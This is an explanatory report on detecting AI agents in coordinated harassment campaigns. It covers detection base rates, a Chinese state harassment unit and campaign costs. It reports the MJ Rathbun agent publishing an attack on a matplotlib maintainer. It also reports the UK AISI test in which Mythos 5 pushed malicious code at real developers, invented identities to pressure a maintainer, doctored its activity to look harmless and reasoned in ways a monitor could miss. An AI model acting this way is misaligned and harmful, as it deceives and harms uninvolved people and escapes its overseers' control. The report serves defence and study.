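# Detecting AI agents that run coordinated harassment campaigns on social platforms

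## What is a coordinated harassment campaign, and what would it mean to detect an AI agent in one?

A coordinated harassment campaign is an organised effort to intimidate or silence a person or small group by using many social-media accounts against them at once. The accounts may post insults under everything the target writes, fill the target's inbox, or send the platform false complaints until it restricts the target's account. Until recently, a person had to write each hostile message or a script had to copy it. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can now write a new message each time. An LLM agent is software in which such a model chooses and carries out a series of actions, so it can also read the target's posts, pick one to answer and run the account that answers. People who defend targets therefore want to know whether software is behind an attack.

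### Pile-ons, brigading and mass reporting

A pile-on happens when many accounts direct hostile posts at one target within a short time. It is often unorganised, as when a post goes viral and thousands of strangers each add an angry reply. Brigading is an organised effort to direct many accounts at a target. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines it as coordinated harassment that aims to intimidate and silence people, often through repetitive direct messages or mass comments on their posts. Meta defines mass reporting as the coordinated abuse of complaint tools to get accounts or posts wrongly taken down, "typically with the intent of silencing people".

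Neither definition requires a fake account. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes the first networks that Meta removed under these two rules. These networks relied heavily on real accounts. An anti-vaccination movement in Italy and France used a mix of authentic, duplicate and fake accounts to swamp doctors, journalists and politicians with comments. A Vietnamese network that filed false complaints against critics of the government used mostly authentic and duplicate accounts.

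A sockpuppet is an account that poses as an independent person but is run by someone who also runs other accounts. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up a group of accounts and benefits from it. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) defines a bot as an account that a computer program controls, whether benign or harmful. Sockpuppets are not always bots, since one person can run twelve accounts by hand. Some bots deceive nobody, such as a weather-alert account that says it is automated.

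Meta has a separate term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) stresses that Meta enforces this rule against the deception, whatever the accounts post. Much of the research on coordination developed around CIB, but the concept only partly fits harassment. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 125 papers, treats authenticity and harmfulness as independent. Arab Spring protesters who hid their identities from the police were inauthentic but largely harmless. Hate groups that organise under their own names are authentic and harmful, and a tool that looks for false identities will miss harassment by groups like these.

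Pile-ons and brigades are also hard to distinguish in practice. In *Brigading & Mass Harassment* (2021), slides for a policy meeting, Facebook staff admitted that they had no broadly accepted method of detecting or measuring brigading. Some outside experts they consulted warned that organised attacks and spontaneous anger would be hard to tell apart, because either can contain the other. Facebook responded by grading levels of coordination, from none, through open calls to action, to extensive or covert networks.

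### How a campaign can work with almost no audience

Propaganda has to reach people. OpenAI grades covert influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far the material has spread. An operation that plants its articles in mainstream news outlets rates a 4. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese unit that did badly at reaching people. A ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement had asked the model to polish the unit's status reports. By the user's count, the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts, about 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

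Yet the same user also reported that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. The user was describing their own side's success, and OpenAI could not verify all of the claims; three of the accounts that the unit had attacked were still active at the end of November 2025. Even if the user exaggerated, a campaign like this can work without a wide audience. An insult can have its intended effect if only the target sees it, and a false complaint can succeed if a moderator or an automated filter accepts it. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, wrote of this case in OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that it was "not persuasion in the traditional sense", and that anyone counting likes and retweets was missing the point. Baker preferred to measure the size and permanence of the institution behind the campaign, which helps in judging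 a state but is not much use to someone deciding whether to keep posting. For the target, the relevant measure is whether they have gone quiet, and a platform that sorts its review queue by reach will put this kind of campaign near the bottom.

### Three levels of AI involvement

AI can enter a campaign at three levels, which differ in how much a person still decides.

At the AI-assisted level, a person posts or sends what a model produced. For example, the Chinese unit's reports suggested that staff had backed some of their false complaints with AI-generated "screenshots", but people chose the victims and filed the complaints.

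At the automated level, a fixed program posts the model's text. Meta describes a commercial operation in Israel that connected clusters of fake accounts to an AI company's API, an interface that lets one program use another, to produce comments in bulk that fitted the posts they appeared under. This was not harassment, because the comments were meant to boost the operation's own pages, but the same method could produce hostile comments.

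An autonomous agent decides whom to address, what to say and when. In early 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun, which its operator had set up to contribute code to scientific software, published a 1,100-word attack on a maintainer of the Python library matplotlib who had rejected its code. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted alone, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The maintainer had the agent's public activity log, its configuration file and a statement from its operator, but still could not be sure how autonomously it had acted, which would be much harder to judge from the hostile posts alone.

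The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that came closer to a campaign than one agent writing one article does. An agent working on a hacking exercise created several fake identities, without instructions to deceive anyone, and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The most extreme case at the autonomous level is the swarm, which *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) defines as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memory, pursue shared objectives in varied words, adapt to reactions as they come, need minimal human oversight and can work across platforms. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which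 people supply strategy, local knowledge and access to accounts while models supply volume and variation. If they are right, a detector built to recognise only operations run entirely by agents would target the rarer kind.

### Four different questions

Somebody who asks whether "AI is behind" an attack may mean any of these:

1. Did a machine write this text?
2. Does software run this account?
3. Does one operator or group run these accounts together?
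4. Is this person under organised attack?

Anyone who has a text can try to tell from its wording whether a machine wrote it. Knowing that a machine did would justify very little action, and at most a platform might add a label. Many people draft or translate their posts with a chatbot, and banning that would punish them for how they write. In a mass-reporting campaign, there may be no public text to examine.

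To decide whether software runs an account, an investigator needs behavioural signals, which are evidence from what the account does rather than how its posts are worded. They include when it posts, how fast it replies, how it was registered and from what device. If software does run the account, the platform can reasonably label it as automated, ask for proof that a person is present, or remove it where the rules forbid undisclosed bots. Showing that an account is automated does not prove harassment, since the agent may only be posting football scores.

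An investigator has to compare many accounts to show that they are run together, because no single account's record can show it. Mannocci and colleagues describe the data as a list of actions, each with a type, a target or content, and a time. The first step, detection, is to find groups of accounts whose actions look coordinated. The second, characterisation, is to work out who the actors are and what they want. The survey separates these steps because actions are usually visible, whereas identity and intent can be concealed. Coordination is often legitimate, or at least within the rules. In June 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and leave them empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), since it involved no fake accounts and no attempt to mislead Facebook's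 users. Removing a whole network therefore requires evidence of deception or abuse as well as coordination.

The last question is whether the target is facing a coordinated attack, judging by how many hostile messages arrive, how quickly, from whom, and whether someone called for them elsewhere. Meta's *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021) announced a rule under which the company removes coordinated mass harassment of people at heightened risk of offline harm even when no single post breaks a rule, though it says it needs additional context to do so. Evidence of such an attack can justify shielding the target immediately, before anyone knows whether the attackers are people, programs or both. Penalizing the attackers requires more evidence. Facebook's slides proposed disabling entire networks when a state or a covert adversarial group was behind the attack, but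 only removing posts and issuing strikes when people had followed a call to go after a vulnerable person. They also proposed blocking Messenger features when the abuse arrived by private message.

### Who can see what

Nobody holds the data for all four questions.

| Observer | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Registration details, devices, the timing of actions, complaints that users file | Planning that happens elsewhere, the prompts behind a post, activity on other platforms |
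| AI company | What its own users ask for and what its models produce | Where the text ends up, and anything that a competitor's model or a privately run model writes |
| Outside researcher | Public posts and whatever data the platform releases | Devices, complaints, inboxes, accounts already removed |
| Target | The messages that arrive, pressure outside the platform, the effect on their own life | Who runs the accounts, and who filed the complaints |

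Platforms have a large advantage over outside researchers. Meta noticed one scam network because a few devices were connected to a disproportionate number of accounts. It found another partly through oddities at registration, even though the accounts lay dormant and posted almost nothing. An outside researcher could not have found either signal in public data. AI companies also have a limited view. OpenAI traced comments that one user had generated to a range of accounts on X and Telegram, but could not confirm how the text had got there, and it notes that only platforms hold the evidence for some of what the Chinese unit claimed. That unit also reported using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, and The Shamblog points out that no single company could therefore see everything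 the agent was doing.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Recall and precision measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of guilty accounts that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged accounts that are guilty. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common guilty accounts are among all those the detector examines.

Suppose that a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and that agents run 10,000 of them, a base rate of 1%. A detector catches 95% of the agent-run accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 9,500 agents and miss 500. It will also flag 2% of the other 990,000 accounts, which comes to 19,800. Out of 29,300 flags, only 9,500 are correct, so precision is about 32%. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of innocent accounts that the detector flags:

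precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

On a test set of 10,000 agents and 10,000 humans, the same detector would correctly flag 9,500 agents and wrongly flag 200 humans, so its developer could accurately report a precision of 98%. To reach even 90% precision on the full platform at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false-flag rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

How much these errors matter depends on what the platform does with flagged accounts. If it suspends them all, it removes about two humans for each agent. If it asks each account to pass a quick check, 19,800 people spend about a minute proving they are human. The 9,500 correctly flagged accounts are agents, but they may not be harassing anyone.

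The platform can also search where agents are more common. Suppose 1,000 accounts replied to one target within an hour, and agents run 300 of them. At the same error rates, the detector makes 285 correct flags and 14 false ones, a precision of 95%. But the false positive rate may be higher than 2% in a pile-on, because real people also post quickly, at the same target and about the same thing. A detector that separates agents from ordinary users may do a good deal worse at separating them from angry ones.

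## Have AI agents already harassed people?

AI agents attacked or pressured real people at least twice in 2026, in the MJ Rathbun case and in the UK AI Security Institute's test. The Chinese unit ran the largest harassment effort known to have used AI, but it still depended on hundreds of human staff. All three cases are well documented, though each main account comes from an interested party. The victim described the Rathbun case, the institute reported on its own test that went wrong, and an AI company reported on the Chinese unit.

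### China's "cyber special operations"

The ChatGPT user called the Chinese unit's work "cyber special operations" in the status reports described above. OpenAI banned the account and then searched the public internet for activity that matched the user's claims.

One of the user's drafts mentioned 300 operators in the user's own province, and others referred to equivalent teams elsewhere. OpenAI infers from this that at least hundreds of people worked on the effort across China. According to the user, they used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and had posted millions of times on Chinese networks alone. At different times the user referred to more than 100 tactics, under themes such as suppressing content, exerting psychological pressure and exploiting platforms. Some tactics were offline, such as police officers making false accusations about a suspect to the suspect's employer or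 landlord. In one case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters, and circulated the pictures online as if they were authentic.

According to the user, operators began their attack on Hui Bo, a Chinese dissident with about 11,000 followers on X, by replying to his posts with abuse and provoking him into arguing back. They then filed thousands of complaints about his replies, hoping to trigger X's automated enforcement. They also created dozens of lookalike accounts so that anyone searching for Hui would find a copy instead. The user said that X had restricted Hui's account as a result.

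When OpenAI checked on 29 November 2025, X had restricted the account, and a search for Hui's name returned many profiles with his name and picture, none of them his. OpenAI found five more imitations on Bluesky, all created on 5 December 2024, which fits the user's claim that the unit wanted to take dissidents' names there before the dissidents joined. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints or that they had caused the restriction.

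Moderators would find an attack like this hard to recognise because the posts they review are the victim's own. A person wrote those posts, and some may break a rule. The provocation is in other accounts' replies, which a moderator may never open.

The user also described a more conventional brigading campaign against a pro-Taiwan account on X. Operators claimed to have used more than 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments about it, send its owner terrorist images by direct message, and file false complaints. OpenAI did not match any of this to visible activity, so the user's description is the only evidence for it.

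The best evidence concerns Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and became prime minister soon afterwards. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her. The draft plan included posting and amplifying negative comments, and emailing complaints to Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign that followed most of the original plan, so the unit had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

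OpenAI searched for an odd Japanese hashtag from that status report, which means "right-wing symbiont". It found the hashtag in small quantities on X, Pixiv, Blogspot and YouTube from late October, alongside memes accusing Takaichi of far-right connections. By late November, none of the YouTube videos had more than four views, the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and the tweets typically drew no reaction. By the user's count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI probably saw only what was left.

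In January 2025, one surviving X account from this campaign replied nine times to a single post by Li Ying, a dissident better known as "Teacher Li", with insults and accusations of spying. It then posted nothing until 19 November, when it began attacking Takaichi. OpenAI could connect the two campaigns from the account's history without deciding whether a person or a model had written the tweets.

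The user's other claims were easier to match in some cases than in others:

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found in public |
|---|---|
| Operators announced the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, with a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone | Voice of America had reported exactly such posts from August 2023, and an X account calling itself Jie's "funeral committee" tweeted an obituary that month |
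| A website published sensitive personal details of over 20 dissidents | A site whose logo carries the name the user gave, which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence operation in 2024 |
| Operators smeared three dissidents together in an invented sex scandal | Posts on several platforms, from about mid-2023, that always name the same three people |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that public statements had broken the law | No match |
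| Operators forged US county court papers to make a platform remove content, but did not see the attempt through | No match |

It is less clear how much of this AI did. The user described the unit systematically using AI, mostly models running on its own machines, to monitor and profile targets, translate, create content and write internal documents. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. The posts it found about Takaichi did not appear to come from its models, although a Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated.

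The fake obituary and the sex scandal date from 2023, before either of those language models existed, so the harassment programme was already running when it began using AI. OpenAI's account does not describe software choosing victims or tactics, so the case as a whole stays at the AI-assisted level. Some of the posting may have been automated, but the evidence is inconclusive.

### An agent attacks a software maintainer

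MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer. The agent's operator had set it up with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on one's own machine, and given it its own accounts and a blog. In early February 2026, the agent submitted a change meant to make matplotlib faster. In *Who opened the door?*, chaosguru recounts that Shambaugh had marked that task as an easy first job for new human contributors. He closed the submission, citing matplotlib's policy that AI agents should not be primary contributors without human oversight.

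The agent then researched Shambaugh's history as a contributor, published its article attacking him, and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code, where he and his colleagues would see it. It later published an apology, but the article stayed online.

Shambaugh asked publicly for help working out how the agent had behaved. Robert Lehmann responded with a method for extracting its activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Shambaugh used it to build a fuller record, which he published on The Shamblog. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 continuous hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the attack eight hours after it started.

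Nobody types at regular intervals for 59 hours, so this pattern is good evidence that software was running the account. It is much weaker evidence about who decided to attack Shambaugh, because an operator can send a running agent a short instruction at any time. Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day but doubted that the result meant much. The agent was often responding to other people, so its busy hours probably reflected when American users were awake.

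In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment", apologised, and denied commissioning the post or reading it before publication. In the statement, the operator described supervising the agent little and sending it replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the bad reaction to its post, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

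The operator also shared the agent's "soul document", a plain-English file that sets its personality. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, not to back down when it is right, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no order to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks for getting around a model's safety training. An AI company screening its customers' instructions for malicious intent would have found little to object to.

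Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted without direction at 75%, a personal judgement based on evidence of uneven quality. On The Shamblog he points out that the research and the back-to-back posts of about 1,000 words came too quickly for a person to have produced by hand, and that they contained obvious factual errors typical of language models. The operator's statement reads differently, with spelling mistakes and a more wandering argument. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be strange for a troll.

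But the operator is anonymous, may have invented the soul document, and had obvious reasons to play down their own part. The activity record covers only GitHub, so it would not include any private instructions to the agent. OpenClaw was also attracting a lot of excitement at the time, and an operator who wanted attention might have pretended that the agent was acting alone. One commenter on Shambaugh's post thought the attack departed too sharply from the agent's usual tone and concerns, and suspected that a person was role-playing through it. That kind of pretence is apparently common. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study, which estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

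Even if the agent did act alone, it is unclear where its combativeness came from. Some lines in the soul document read as if a person wrote them, spelling mistakes included. Others read like a model's writing, and OpenClaw's default file includes an instruction for the agent to revise the document as it goes. The operator claimed not to know when the line about not standing down had appeared. The operator may have written a belligerent character and then neglected the agent, or the agent may have made itself belligerent by editing the document.

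The speed and continuity of the work make it unlikely that a person wrote everything by hand. They do not show whether the agent acted alone or received a single hostile instruction, and most of the evidence on that point is the operator's word. A complete log of the messages between the operator and the agent might settle it. Shambaugh thinks the answer matters less than people suppose, because personalised harassment has become easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That seems right for a target, but a platform deciding whether to ban an operator, or a court deciding what the operator intended, would still need to know whether the agent was instructed.

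The case also shows why a target might want to know that an attacker is software. Shambaugh had already recognised MJ Rathbun as an AI agent when the article appeared, so he concluded that the article did not come from an obsessive human who might turn violent. He had long since removed his personal information from data brokers, and he had the time and expertise to draft a public reply the same day. Most people would have had none of these advantages. An Ars Technica reporter covering the story used AI that fabricated quotations from Shambaugh, and the outlet retracted its article and apologised.

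MJ Rathbun probably belongs at the autonomous level. But it was a single account with one article, and nobody needed a detector to find it because it openly presented itself as an AI agent.

### An agent that invented people

The UK AI Security Institute's case involved deception from the start. In July 2026 the institute was testing how well AI agents could attack simulated computer networks. It ran seven models through 122 attempts at a challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data. The institute reported in August that in 10 of those runs, an agent took action against real people and organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

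In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means. It then found a GitHub project that it took to be a source of software for one of the test machines, but the project belonged to developers unconnected to the test. The agent submitted malicious code to the project, researched its maintainers, and created several false identities to urge one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the agent told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." The maintainer refused the code.

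The agent also sent messages and files directly to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind. Agents in later runs found the notes and used the accounts. Nobody at AISI had asked the agents to share accounts, whereas investigators usually assume that accounts which work together have a common operator who planned it.

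The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, a combination unavailable to the public. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem to have no permitted solution. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but it doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because in some runs the agent behaved the same way with correct instructions.

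The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The alert came from general network monitoring, since nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI shut the tests down within an hour and says it has found no real-world harm.

Whether this was harassment is debatable. The agent was trying to get its code approved, not to silence or humiliate anyone. But the maintainer faced what looked like several people pressing for the same thing, when all of them were one agent. An intimidation campaign could use the same method.

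### Did the agent know that its targets were real?

During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was deceiving "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had mistaken them for part of the simulation, the incident would mainly be a lesson about confusing tests. In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The detailed paper behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the episode to examine whether the model had made that mistake.

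On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. From each edited summary, they let the model continue the task on a simulated internet, so that nobody could be harmed, and separately asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

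With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Of the seven models compared, only Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 did not. A model's answers to questions about harm are therefore a poor guide to what it will do in the middle of a long task.

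Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in a kind of motivated reasoning. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer wasn't. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, from any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

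If an agent's reasoning contains this excuse, the automated monitor that a company uses to read that reasoning may fail to flag the misconduct. The paper notes that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed the misconduct in a separate incident involving Mythos 5 for this reason.

The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the July behaviour was a fluke. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party:

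| Model | Developer | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

The researchers cannot say with confidence whether the reassuring figures for the newer Anthropic models reflect better behaviour or just a better ability to recognise a test. Those models were much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty, because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet.

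The models' stated reasons for stopping may be more useful to people who defend platforms than the rates. Opus 5's reasons were mostly that the attack was harmful or outside its task. Mythos 5's were mostly practical obstacles, and in one example it could not get an email address or a GitHub account. Ordinary sign-up checks evidently stopped some attempts that the model's training had not, but the agent in July got past GitHub's checks.

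None of this measures harassment directly. All the scenarios were hacking challenges, and the table counts deliveries of malicious code, not invented identities. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about how the models behave in other settings.

### Has anyone documented an autonomous pile-on?

No case described here shows an AI agent running a coordinated harassment campaign, if that means software choosing a person and directing many accounts against them without human guidance. The Chinese campaigns used many accounts against their victims, but people ran them. MJ Rathbun probably picked its own victim, but it used one account. Mythos 5 came closest. In a test with safeguards off, it chose a person and invented others to pressure them, but it used only several identities and was trying to get code approved. AISI said in August that it had no clear indication of similar activity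 outside testing.

Networks of accounts that post AI-written text exist, but the two examples here did not set out to drive a particular person offline. The fox8 botnet on Twitter used ChatGPT's text largely to promote suspicious websites, and the Israeli commenting operation that Meta removed was boosting its own pages.

There may well be cases that have not been properly documented. One reader of The Shamblog commented that they had deleted a social-media page after a stalker flooded it with 300 bots, programmed with the reader's personal information to post insults. Nobody has verified this, and even if it happened as described, a simple script could have done it without a language model. In mid-November, J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still asking on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment. The only example he linked to was Shambaugh's.

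The lack of a confirmed case is fairly weak evidence that none has occurred. The three incidents above became public because a user pasted internal reports into ChatGPT, because an agent signed its own attack, and because a government institute was monitoring network traffic from its test machines. A private person who received hundreds of hostile messages from agents would usually have no way to prove that agents had sent them.

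## How do language-model agents change the cost of a campaign?

Language-model agents make the writing in a harassment campaign nearly free. They lower the cost of accounts much less, since operators still have to obtain them and platforms keep removing them. How much an operator saves therefore depends on how much they were spending on writing, and some kinds of harassment never needed much of it.

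### Where the money goes

An operator has to get accounts, keep them alive, write the posts, study the target and supervise the work. A simple formula covers all of it:

cost = (accounts × replacement cost) + (posts × cost per post) + (labour hours × wage)

The first term counts every account the campaign uses, including replacements for suspended ones. The second is what the operator pays for a model's output. The third is the time people spend on research, supervision and maintaining accounts. If people write the posts, the second term is zero and the third includes their writing time.

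Labour costs rise quickly when people write the posts. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a network financed from Moscow paid local people to post propaganda. A reporter for the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă joined under a false name for its investigation *Kremlin’s Digital Army (II)* (2025). The top rate was 3,000 lei (about $175) a month for 81 to 100 posts. By the end of June, the network had accepted 26 of the reporter's posts, and it paid $70 in cryptocurrency for the month, or about $2.70 a post.

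The network also needed a lot of management. "Curators" handed out tasks, held group calls and had people check the links recruits submitted, because some recruits passed off old posts as new. One curator had to explain that recipes did not count as political content. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025), which analyses 28,708 posts from 253 of the network's accounts, describes classes in which curators taught recruits to make coordinated posts look personal. A language model varies its wording without such training. Hiring strangers also let undercover journalists into the network. Wage figures don't include this risk, which largely disappears when software does the posting.

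The people who write a campaign's posts may get only a small part of what the client pays. In an article on Philippine trolls held by the AI Incident Database, the researcher Cabanes estimates that 75% to 80% of the money stays with people higher up. If that is right and holds elsewhere, replacing every writer with software would save a client at most a quarter of the bill. Replacing the organisers would save much more, but that requires agents that can plan and supervise a campaign. Meta said in August 2026 that it had not yet seen hostile groups use agents extensively at scale, and that their operations still needed infrastructure, institutional knowledge and coordination that AI alone could not supply.

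### The 2023 estimate

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) was an early attempt to estimate the cost of writing a campaign's posts. Its wage figures came from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll operations, which paid $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and expected 5 to 25 posts an hour. On average, a post written by a person cost about $0.44.

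Musser then supposed that a person reviews a model's drafts instead of writing. Let *w* be the wage and *L* the number of posts a person writes in an hour. The reviewer works *α* times faster than a writer, a share *p* of the drafts is usable, and each draft costs *IC* to generate. The model saves money when

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

Generating a draft cost so little that using a model saves money roughly when *α* > 1/*p*, where *α* is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post, and *p* is the share of drafts that are usable. For example, a reviewer who gets through six drafts in the time it takes to write one post saves money if more than one draft in six is usable. Musser did not know the true speed-up, so the analysis tried values from 2 to 10. On average, the model saved money once about 25% of its drafts were usable. With 75% usable, an operator posting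 ten million tweets would save about $3 million, or two-thirds of the writing cost, with a 95% interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

In this calculation, most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's wages. Musser assumed that most operators would want a person to approve each post, but allowed that full automation might be enough where the aim was distraction and the quality of individual posts did not matter. Harassers may well be in that position, since they lose little if one reply in ten is clumsy.

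The price of a model's output has also fallen sharply. Musser budgeted about 40 tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for model use) for each post. An agent that reads the target's post, the thread and its own instructions before it replies might use 3,000. At the GPT-4 rate that Musser quoted, $60 per million tokens, such a reply would have cost 18 cents, no cheaper than one from a fast, badly paid human. Until 30 July 2026, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum. In late November, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gave prices of $0.10 and $0.50 for the model's successor, GPT-6 Luna.

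Musser assumed the organisation already had accounts and left their cost out of the calculation, but said that maintaining a large stock of them often costs more than producing the content.

### What an account costs

Most platforms ask a new user for a phone number and text a code to it. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards charge a fee to receive these codes for other people. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in Science, Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues introduce the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of this service for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

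The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for account verifications in the year to July 2025. A verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. By platform, the global average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok. The averages are based on list prices, weighted by the number of verifications in stock, and a listed verification may not work. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider succeeded 21% of the time and another more than 90%.

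Price differences between countries matter less than they seem to, because an operator can register an account where it is cheap and use it to attack someone elsewhere. On Facebook, few people would notice. Telegram and WhatsApp tie an account to a visible phone number, so an operator who wants to look local has to buy a local one. Verifications averaged $0.89 on Telegram and $1.02 on WhatsApp, and rose by 12% and 15% respectively in the month before national elections. An operator pays about ten times as much per account to fill a target's WhatsApp inbox as to comment under the target's posts on X.

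Ready-made accounts can cost even less than a verification. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, written for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) averaged account prices across three markets in 2025. They also bought likes, comments and followers, and five weeks later checked how many of the accounts that delivered them were gone. The last column below is the price divided by the share of accounts that remained, a rough calculation from their figures.

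| Platform | Price of an account (euro cents) | Gone after five weeks | Price per surviving account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 8 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 15 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 26 |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 1,788 |

A fake account on X cost less than a fifth as much as one on TikTok, but X removed so many more that the two cost about the same once removals are counted. Accounts on VKontakte, the Russian network, were expensive and very often removed. The calculation is rough because the removed accounts were not the ones whose prices the researchers had averaged, and because accounts that sell likes behave differently from accounts that send abuse. Reporting fake accounts had little effect. When the researchers reported a sample, no platform removed more than a quarter,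 and X removed 2.5%.

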